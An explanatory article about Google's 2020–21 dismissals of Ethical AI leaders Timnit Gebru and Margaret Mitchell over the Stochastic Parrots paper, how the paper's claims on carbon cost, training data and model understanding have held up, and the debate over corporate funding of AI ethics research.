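# The Stochastic Parrots Paper, Google's Removal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the Founding of DAIR

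## What happened between Google and the leaders of its Ethical AI team?

Computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell together led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people in the company's research division who studied the social consequences of artificial intelligence. On 2 December 2020 Google ended Gebru's employment during a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a research paper she co-wrote about the risks of large language models. On 19 February 2021 it fired Mitchell, one of her co-authors. Gebru says Google fired her too, while the company has maintained that she resigned.

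A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. A large language model has a very large number of parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. By 2020, Google had a commercial stake in these models. It began using them for one in ten English-language searches in the United States in late 2019, and for nearly all English-language searches about a year later, according to CNN's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*.

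### The two leaders and their field

Gebru and Mitchell belonged to the AI ethics community, which studies the harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies. A separate existential-safety community works to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2020 its members were mostly concerned with systems that nobody had yet built. According to Simonite (2021), in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Gebru wrote on Facebook in 2016 that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers, not about machines taking over the world.

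Gebru trained in computer vision at Stanford and then worked at Microsoft Research. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published a study of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services made almost no errors on white men but misclassified up to 35% of dark-skinned women. Gebru also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. Samy Bengio managed them, and above him were Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research.

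The team had some influence. It devised "model cards", short statements of where an algorithm performs well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. It also helped persuade the company to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers.

Relations with management were still poor. Gebru and Mitchell complained to Dean about the treatment of women in Google's research groups, and in 2019 they and two colleagues circulated a document on the subject. Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One Google researcher, speaking anonymously to Simonite, called her behaviour "very far outside the norm" and cited a heated argument on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. Gebru does not deny that the argument was heated but says it did some good.

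### The paper and the order to withdraw it

In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees, none of them from Ethical AI, had met to discuss the future of language models. That month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, but she proposed a joint paper and sent an outline within two days. About a month later, the seven authors, five of them at Google, submitted the paper to FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which Gebru had helped to found.

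People inside Google knew about the paper. When Gebru told Dean in October what she was drafting, he replied that it was not his area but that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, who asked for a copy. Bender confirmed to CNN that she and her co-authors had also sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, including some they expected it to annoy.

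Google requires its researchers to clear papers internally before submitting them to a conference or journal, a review that traditionally checked for such things as trade secrets. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters on 23 December 2020 that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review that year, in June according to three employees. Researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, officials asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study of recommendation systems, but added that they need not hide the real problems. Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper went through this extra review.

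On Thursday 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia called a meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. She told Gebru that the authors must retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru told Bloomberg that the alternative was to take the Google employees' names off it (the interview ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*).

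Gebru asked what was wrong with the paper and who had said so. In response, Bengio read her a confidential document on Thanksgiving Day, which he was not allowed to hand over. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, which Simonite relied on, the document said that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls described. It proposed no specific edits. Gebru spent the rest of the day writing a six-page reply and sent it on Friday, asking for at least openness to further conversation. She told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia answered on Monday 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

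### Two emails and an exit

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. She also asked for meetings with Dean and another executive about the treatment of researchers. If Google refused, she said she would leave after enough time to steady her team.

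The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Colleagues on the list had been compiling a report on how few women the organisation was hiring (about 14% of that year's recruits), and Gebru advised them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn’t make a difference". She argued that leaders faced no penalty for missing their diversity goals and that people who pressed the matter made their own working lives worse. As an example, she wrote that she had heard nothing from the public relations and policy staff about her paper for two months, and had then been ordered to retract it without being allowed to see the feedback or know who gave it. She closed by urging her readers to work on holding leaders accountable and to think about "what types of pressures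 can also be applied from the outside".

Google answered the next evening, while Gebru was on holiday. One of her staff messaged her first to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia rejected her conditions and said that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects", adding that parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had cut off her corporate account.

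Dean gave Google's version to staff on Thursday 3 December, in an email that Platformer also printed and that he later made public. He wrote that Google received the paper one day before the conference deadline, when it requires two weeks, and that the paper was submitted without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, a cross-functional team found that it fell below the company's standard because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had responded with conditions for staying, including that she be told the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date". Google accepted "her decision to resign". Dean also regretted that she had told hundreds of colleagues to stop work on diversity programmes, which loosely paraphrased her email. She did write that diversity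 targets and mentoring schemes achieve nothing, but she told people to stop writing documents and suggested other ways of getting the same result.

Google and Gebru agree on much of what happened. Both accept that the authors submitted the paper before the cross-functional review was done, and that someone at Google had approved the submission (Dean concedes this in his email, and Gebru says it was her manager). They also agree that Google then told the authors to withdraw the paper, that Gebru set conditions and spoke of leaving if they weren't met, that Google refused the conditions, and that her employment ended sooner than she had proposed.

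The complaint about lateness is the weakest part of Google's case. Gebru denied that two weeks was a real requirement, and told CNN that her team had found that Google approved most of 140 recent research papers within a day of submission. Her own team did the count, so it should be treated with some caution. But even if Dean was right about the rule, a missed deadline explains only why the second review came late, not why Gebru and her coauthors could not answer it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, doubted Google's other objection, which concerned the paper's coverage of the literature. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported his comment that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for their coverage of the literature.

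Gebru complained that Google gave her an order and would not discuss it. She did hear some reasons, since Bengio read her the objections, and Dean could truthfully write that she and her coauthors had received feedback. But she had no written copy of the objections to work from, did not know who the critics were, and had no chance to revise the paper. Google did negotiate over another paper in the same weeks. That paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted passages from their training text, which was hardly flattering to Google. Dave and Dastin found that the researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with the company's reviewers and cut a discussion of legal risks, and Google published the paper. Google told Simonite that it treated Gebru differently because managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

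Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. One employee with experience of the review process told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival "responsible AI" groups that had closer ties to the product teams. Gebru blamed a mixture of racism, sexism and censorship, though she also told MIT Technology Review that she was still trying to work out what had happened and did not think the paper alone explained it.

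### Was it a resignation?

According to Dean, Gebru said that she would leave on a date to be agreed if Google did not meet her demands. Google did not meet them, so in the company's view she had offered to resign and it only had to accept. This argument has some merit. Someone who says "do this or I go" leaves the choice to her employer, who might well prefer a quick departure to a slow one, especially when she is a manager who has just told a large mailing list that the company's internal channels are useless.

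Google did not accept the offer Gebru had made. She had proposed to leave at a later date, still to be agreed, and had a reason for the delay. Kacholia rejected both her conditions and the timing, which left only a statement that Gebru meant to resign at some point, and she could still have withdrawn that. Dave and Dastin report Google's position as having accepted and expedited a resignation, but Google alone decided to expedite it. Kacholia also cited misconduct, which is a reason to dismiss someone and is unnecessary when a company is only agreeing to a resignation.

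Dean, Gebru and Simonite all paraphrase the email, and its exact wording would matter. "I will resign if" would support Google's account more than "we can discuss a last date". Based on the paraphrases, the most natural description seems to be that Gebru threatened to resign and Google removed her before she had either resigned or backed down. "Fired" describes this better than "resigned", but it leaves out her ultimatum.

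### The protest

Gebru announced her removal on Twitter the same night. According to Kahn's *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020), more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed an open letter supporting her by mid-morning on Friday in California. By March 2021, nearly 2,700 Google employees and over 4,300 others had signed. The signatories accused the company of "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation, and demanded that it explain its decision on the paper. Dean replied that Google had a strong record of publishing work that "challenges the status quo", according to Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff an investigation and apologised that the affair had led some of them to question their place at the company.

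On 16 December the remaining members of the Ethical AI team sent Pichai a list of demands. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020), which drew on a copy of the list, reported that they wanted Kacholia removed from their management chain, apologies to Gebru from Kacholia and Dean, a public commitment to academic integrity, and an offer for Gebru to return "at a higher level". They also alleged that Kacholia had shut Bengio, Gebru's manager, out of the decision, according to *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020). The same article reported that nine members of Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Pichai that day to ask how Google planned to review the firing and what its policies were for publishing research.

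### The firing of Margaret Mitchell

Before Gebru's removal, Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen Google's claim that it could police itself. Afterwards she stayed on as the team's leader and criticised the company in public, at one point tweeting a long internal memo on the removal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she also wrote a script to search her corporate Gmail account for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* cites a source who said she was searching company correspondence for material to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment.

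Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January. In a statement printed on 20 January in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021), the company said its systems had detected that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external ...". Google investigated, and on 19 February Mitchell tweeted that she was fired. The company said it had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell told CNN she had "no doubt" that the real causes were her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru.

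These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A script that collects years of notes could easily move thousands of files, and notes on incidents at work will contain information about colleagues. So Mitchell may have broken the rules Google cited while doing what her sympathisers describe. Google's statements name kinds of material but no particular document, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the company would have dismissed a less troublesome manager for the same thing.

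### Google's investigation and its changes

Earlier on the day it fired Mitchell, Google told employees that its inquiry into Gebru's exit was over. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), which broke the news, reported that Google declined to say what the inquiry had found. Dean wrote to staff that the company should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry, but Bloomberg, which saw the message, noted that he did not apologize directly to Gebru.

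In his memo, Dean announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that Google would more than double its employee retention staff. CNN reported that diversity and inclusion would count in the performance evaluations of everyone from vice president upwards. This came fairly close to the accountability that Gebru, in her email to the list, had said was missing. Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals and priorities. A Google source later told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which was a move away from what Gebru had asked for. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher as company announces* (2021) quoted Gebru's comment that day that the company had fired her for asking for things it now said it should probably do, "without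 holding anyone accountable".

On 18 February Google put Marian Croak, the executive who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper the previous autumn, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI that took in ten existing teams, including Ethical AI. Grant and Bass (2021) noted that she would report to Jeff Dean. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, said that Croak had gone through the team's demands with its members point by point in December and that the meetings had seemed to make progress.

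## What did the paper argue, and how have its claims fared?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big. The paper is a critical review with no new experiments or data analysis, and most of its evidence was already in print when Google demanded the paper's withdrawal.

The published version lists four authors. Bender and Gebru are joint first authors, followed by Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The last is an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who still worked at Google when the final text was due in January 2021. Google would not let its staff appear as authors. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators.

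### Environmental and financial cost

Training a large model keeps hundreds or thousands of processors busy for days or weeks. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to suffer environmental harm from training ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the local language. The expense of training also shuts out researchers without rich employers. By one estimate, a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing.

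That estimate and the paper's main carbon figure both came from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. The carbon figure is for an architecture search, in which a computer tries many variations on a neural network's design and keeps the best. The network was a Transformer, the type behind modern language models. Strubell's team estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times the 5 tonnes or so that an average person is responsible for in a year.

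The real figure was much lower. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), published in April, a month after the parrots paper, put it at 3.2 tonnes, less than eight months of one person's emissions. Most of the team worked at Google, including co-author Jeff Dean, and they could measure the search on the hardware that had run it. They calculated that the earlier estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high.

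Most of the error arose because Strubell's team assumed that every trial used a full-size model, whereas Google's researchers had searched among small stand-in models and scaled up only the winners. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation, and Google's efficient chips and data centres account for the remaining factor of nearly five. The $150,000 figure is based on the same search, so it is presumably far too high as well. Another Google paper, *Primer* (2021), reported about 2 tonnes for a different search, but that number was scaled from the 3.2-tonne figure, so it isn't an independent check.

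Dean had complained that the paper ignored work on making models more efficient. The correction partly supports him, because the number was badly wrong and Google's efficiency was part of the reason. But nobody had published the 3.2-tonne figure when the authors were writing in autumn 2020. Google held the records, and a reviewer who knew of them could have asked for a change to one sentence. Patterson and colleagues concede that the use of small stand-ins "may not be obvious" to outsiders. They also endorse Strubell's call, which the parrots paper repeats, for researchers to report training time and treat efficiency as a measure of quality.

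The published paper does cite work on smaller and greener models, but it is harder to say how much of this was in the draft that Google saw. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg, who had read an earlier draft, called the final version much improved. In September 2022, after the mistake had been corrected, Bender's slides still gave 284 tonnes and described it simply as the emissions of a Transformer's training procedure.

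The mistaken figure was a poor example of a real environmental problem. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the models the paper was about, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly double that figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, Meta reported training emissions of 8,930 tonnes, before counting its purchases of renewable energy.

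| Computation | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Years of an average person's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, as Strubell's team estimated it | 284 | 57 |
| The same search, as Google ran it | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Training GPT-3 | 552 | 110 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | 1,786 |

Running models usually takes more energy than training them, as both papers acknowledged. In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. At that rate, the electricity used to train GPT-3 would power more than five billion prompts. Savings per prompt have not reduced total energy use, though. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in data centres' energy use had not happened. But the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours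 in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 by 2030, with AI as the main cause of growth.

### Training data

Developers get most of their training text from the web. Bender and colleagues argue that even a large sample of the web overrepresents dominant views, because marginalized people drop out at several stages. Internet access is uneven. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users in 2016 were men. Moderation also drives some people away. One ethnographer documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who had sent them.

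Filtering removes still more, including pages by and for LGBTQ people. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a 745-gigabyte collection of web text, leaves out any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words. The filter is meant to remove pornography, and most of the words concern sex, but the list also includes "twink", a term common among gay men.

The paper gave no measurement to support this inference. Later in 2021, Jesse Dodge, Mitchell and colleagues studied the corpus and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

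Bender and colleagues say that developers who collect data this way run up "documentation debt," meaning that nobody has recorded what is in the dataset and it is now too large for anyone to do so. They propose budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as that budget can document.

Goldberg endorsed most of the paper but objected to its focus on model size. A small model trained on bad text will be just as racist, he argued, so the problem is the quality of the data and size is a distraction. He also found the paper politically one-sided. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, he argued, which makes it useless for detecting abuse, and a historian might want a model that reflects how people really wrote. Gebru answered on social media that "size" included the dataset's size. One reader commented under Goldberg's essay that raw web text isn't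 a fair sample of how people use language either, and that models can exaggerate its biases.

Goldberg seems right that nothing in the argument makes a large dataset bad in itself. The practical objection to size, that people can't check a huge collection as they can a small one, now looks too strong. Dodge and colleagues, working outside Google, documented much of its corpus after it was built. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes seconds to match passages in a model's output to identical passages among the trillions of words in its training text. It works because the institute publishes its data, which most developers don't. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of AI companies, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

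### Misdirected research

After Google released BERT, an early large language model, in 2018, researchers put great effort into testing it and its successors on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with a public ranking. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from the field's main conferences cited BERT. They thought much of this effort was wasted, because a model can pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. In one experiment they cite, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT came close to untrained people at choosing the premise that completes an argument, but mostly by relying on cues such as the word "not". When they rewrote the test so that the cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

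The opportunity cost is hard to assess, since nobody knows what the same people would have discovered otherwise. But research on large models produced far more than high test scores. One benefit of scale, according to Patterson and colleagues, is that GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples, whereas smaller models needed retraining each time.

The warning about rankings has held up better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and the site let companies choose which results to publish. Publishing only the best of 27 results would raise a company's rank even if the variants were equally good.

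### Fluent text with nobody behind it

When people read, they automatically form an idea of who wrote the words and what the writer meant. Bender and colleagues argue that people do this with a language model's output too, even though it has no writer. The paper calls the output "seemingly coherent" because the reader supplies the coherence.

Several of the risks the paper describes follow from this, because text enters a conversation without anyone answering for its truth. Extremists could fill a message board with invented sympathisers so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. Mistakes are also hard to notice in a fluent translation, and the paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

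Readers do mistake models for people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat with a person and a model simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, 73% of the time. Accountability is easier to restore than the paper might suggest, since a court can assign it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for its chatbot's bad advice about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling fits a footnote in the paper, which allows that the organisation deploying a system might be accountable, but such rulings do little about text whose source nobody can trace.

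### Recommendations

Bender and colleagues want researchers to weigh energy and money before starting a project, to choose and document data deliberately, and to study how a model gets its results as well as how high it scores. They recommend "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and early consultation with the people a system could affect. They do not ask for a ban on large models, and they consider what would be lost by moving away from them. Better speech recognition, for example, helps deaf people through automatic captions. If that turned out to need large models, developers might keep the models and watermark generated text so that it can be detected. They are firmest about software that imitates people, which they call "a bright line in ethical AI development".

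By 2022 Bender was reporting that development had not slowed. She answered "Yes, but…" to the question of whether documentation had become more common. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an event page from the institute Gebru founded, said that many of the harms had already occurred.

### Do language models understand anything?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data by probability and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) The paper also claims that the text has no communicative intent or model of the world behind it, and that nobody is accountable for it.

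The first two draw on Bender and Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which defines meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends. In the paper's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable. It eventually predicts replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the pair. It can manage small talk, but then the other islander describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks how it went when her friend built one. Later a bear attacks, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a coconut or a bear is. *Climbing towards NLU* concludes that a system that learns only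 from form, the words themselves, has no way to learn meaning.

Goldberg did not dispute this part, and even wrote that "Smaller models are also stochastic parrots". It was challenged by research into the internal workings of models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the state of the board, and when they altered that record, its choice of moves changed to match. Like the octopus, the network had only form to learn from, but it learned something about the game that produced the form.

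*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the second line, and it wrote towards that ending. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin, and swapping in California made it answer Sacramento. The team said the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the Stochastic Parrots paper's phrase "haphazardly stitching" describes both of these cases poorly.

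The parrot description fits some recent mathematics less well. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain type of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. As the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, the model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Proof-checking software, which tests each logical step, accepted a formal version, so the result can't be attributed to a generous reader finding coherence in fluent prose. The octopus was supposed to be unable to produce this kind of new construction.

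Bender and Koller, who made the octopus argument, allow that a system might learn meaning if its training data ties words to something else, and developers now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that "stochastic parrot" was coined for systems that had only learned to predict text, and that current ones are nothing like them. Limiting the octopus argument to text-only systems makes it easier to defend, but it then no longer covers most of the systems people use. The Othello result is a problem even for this narrower version, unless a board position doesn't count as meaning.

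The evidence on communicative intent is less clear. A model that picks its rhyme in advance has a plan of some sort, but planning a sentence is different from wanting somebody to believe something, and neither experiment tested for that. A machine solving an Olympiad problem won't persuade someone who thinks intent requires experience or a stake in the conversation. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges argues that the Stochastic Parrots paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and another making a claim about meaning that is irrelevant or wrong. Separating the two seems about right, since biased training data and untraceable text do harm whether or not the model understands them.

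In a close reading of the parrot passage that October, Salvaggio (2026) noted that the analogy had become "increasingly contested". Both Bender and Mitchell published updates during the year. Mitchell's makes a partial concession. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, she distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and says the systems are not stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating software as human.

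Bender conceded less. In May 2026 she replied that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. She had described the phrase similarly before, telling WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that it was "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems don't understand. Her reply is fair for part of the definition, because developers do train language models to predict strings of text, and no experiment will show otherwise. But the definition also includes a claim about what happens inside the machine, and that claim could be false even as part of a description.

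In the paper, Bender and colleagues write that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", in a wish to communicate or in an idea of what the reader is thinking. They add that it "can't have been", which is a claim about what such systems are able to do, not just a description of them. The word "any" makes it a stretch to read "grounded" narrowly, so that an internal map doesn't count until something like sight or touch connects it to real places. The reason they give, that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, is too weak to support the claim. It is a reason to doubt that a model has intentions towards its reader, but it has no bearing on whether a model could learn from text how an Othello board changes or which state Dallas is in.

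## What followed outside Google, and what was DAIR built to do?

Samy Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, resigned from Google on 6 April 2021 after about 14 years there. His farewell email mentioned neither of them. But he had written on Facebook in December that he was stunned to see Google remove Gebru without consulting him, and people familiar with the matter said the firings had influenced his decision, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that Google had also cut his responsibilities in February, when it put the Ethical AI team under Marian Croak. Croak told staff that the company wanted a manager who could concentrate on the subject. Apple announced in May that it had hired Bengio. In *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist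 who resigned after colleagues' firings*, Dave and Nellis (2021) cited two people who said he would probably lead a new AI research unit.

At least two Google engineers had already quit in protest at Gebru's removal. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, a researcher and a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, left in 2022 to work for Gebru's new institute, DAIR. They published their resignation letters in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). Hanna's last day at Google was 2 February 2022, and she joined DAIR the next day as director of research. Baker planned to leave at the end of that month. Some later accounts wrongly date their move to February 2023.

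In her letter, Hanna also disputed part of Jeff Dean's defence, his claim that Google's publication review drew on a wide range of people, including social scientists. Hanna, a sociologist, wrote that she was one of only a handful of social scientists on the staff and knew this to be false. She was equally sceptical of Google's promise to double its AI ethics staff. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), she said that the doubling "definitely hasn’t happened". She had left four months earlier, but Google declined to give a number that could have answered her.

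### Refusing Google's money

In early March 2021 FAccT, the conference about to publish the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended Google's sponsorship. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money* reported that Gebru, a co-founder of the conference, took no part in the decision. The suspension was mild. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told Inside Higher Ed that Google's researchers could still attend and present their work. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* quoted him as saying that Google would be on "equal footing" with other applicants the next year. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* pointed out that FAccT kept the support of DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google.

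FAccT's steering committee voted down both Google and Meta as potential sponsors for 2022, according to Barocas and Hildebrandt's *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023). It accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, a fifth of that year's sponsorship money, and companies supplied 71% of the total. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes might exclude only companies that had recently been in the news, even when others had much in common with them.

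Some academics refused Google's money or invitations. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, had applied for a research grant in November 2020 because he thought Google was building a leading ethics team. When Google offered him $60,000 the following March, he declined it in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell. Google said it had given more than 6,500 grants over 15 years and he was the first person to refuse one. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 in 2018 for work on data storage, said he would accept no more Google funding. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell, was one of two academics who stayed away from an invitation-only Google robotics event.

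On 10 May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, ended their sponsorships with Google. In a joint statement (2021), they condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell, and April Christina Curley, a Black former employee, and asked to meet Google's leaders. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, so its decision is less surprising than those of the other two groups.

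These refusals were sincere, and some were costly to the people who made them, but they didn't amount to a boycott. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, remained open to Google's sponsorship. Stark, whose own department had enough money, noted that many researchers could not afford to do what he had done. Google had more reason to worry about its reputation. When an employee asked about outsiders who now read the company's papers with more scepticism, Dean replied that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing good research, including on responsible AI.

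### Can a company host research on its own products?

Google's critics concluded that any company that employs the people who study its products can review their papers and fire them, and has a motive to do both when the findings are bad for business. An employee group, Google Walkout for Change, asked universities to stop taking Google's money until outsiders could enforce standards of research integrity at the company. It also wanted conferences to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited.

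Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made the fullest version of the argument in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, using evidence from medicine. Company money can distort a field without anyone falsifying anything. Tobacco companies paid for research into heredity and cancer, and their lawyers then cited it as independent evidence that the cause of lung disease was uncertain. Reviews of drug trials have found that sponsored studies favour the sponsor even when their methods are sound, partly because unfavourable results go unpublished. Young and colleagues see Google's attempt to stop the Stochastic Parrots paper as the same practice. Large technology companies also fund university researchers. VentureBeat cited an analysis in which nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken such funding.

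The parrots paper was still published, which complicates its use as an example of suppressed research. Two of its authors worked for a university, so Google could not withdraw it for everyone. A paper written entirely inside the company might have been suppressed without outsiders ever hearing of it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often research is suppressed, which is a reason for suspicion but also makes the suspicion hard to test.

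Defenders of company research reply that outsiders don't have the access they need to study these systems. Developers hold the models, the training data, the records of use and most of the computing power. For example, it took a team with inside access at Google to correct the mistaken carbon figure in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that research may have more effect when companies take an interest in it, and that sponsorship works as a kind of tax on the firms that cause the problems. They also doubt that foundations are an alternative free of industry ties, since many draw on fortunes made in industry and invest their endowments in the same companies that a conference might want to avoid.

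Both sides can find support in an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Pymetrics gave researchers at Northeastern University its source code, which no outsider could otherwise have examined. It also paid them, and they agreed to test only certain criteria it supplied. The resulting paper had eight authors, four of whom worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues call this conflicted research, and they are right that readers should discount it. But the useful part of the arrangement was access, which Pymetrics could in principle have given without the money, the company co-authors or the limits on the researchers' questions. Companies tend to offer all of these together because nobody requires them to give access.

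### An institute with other incentives

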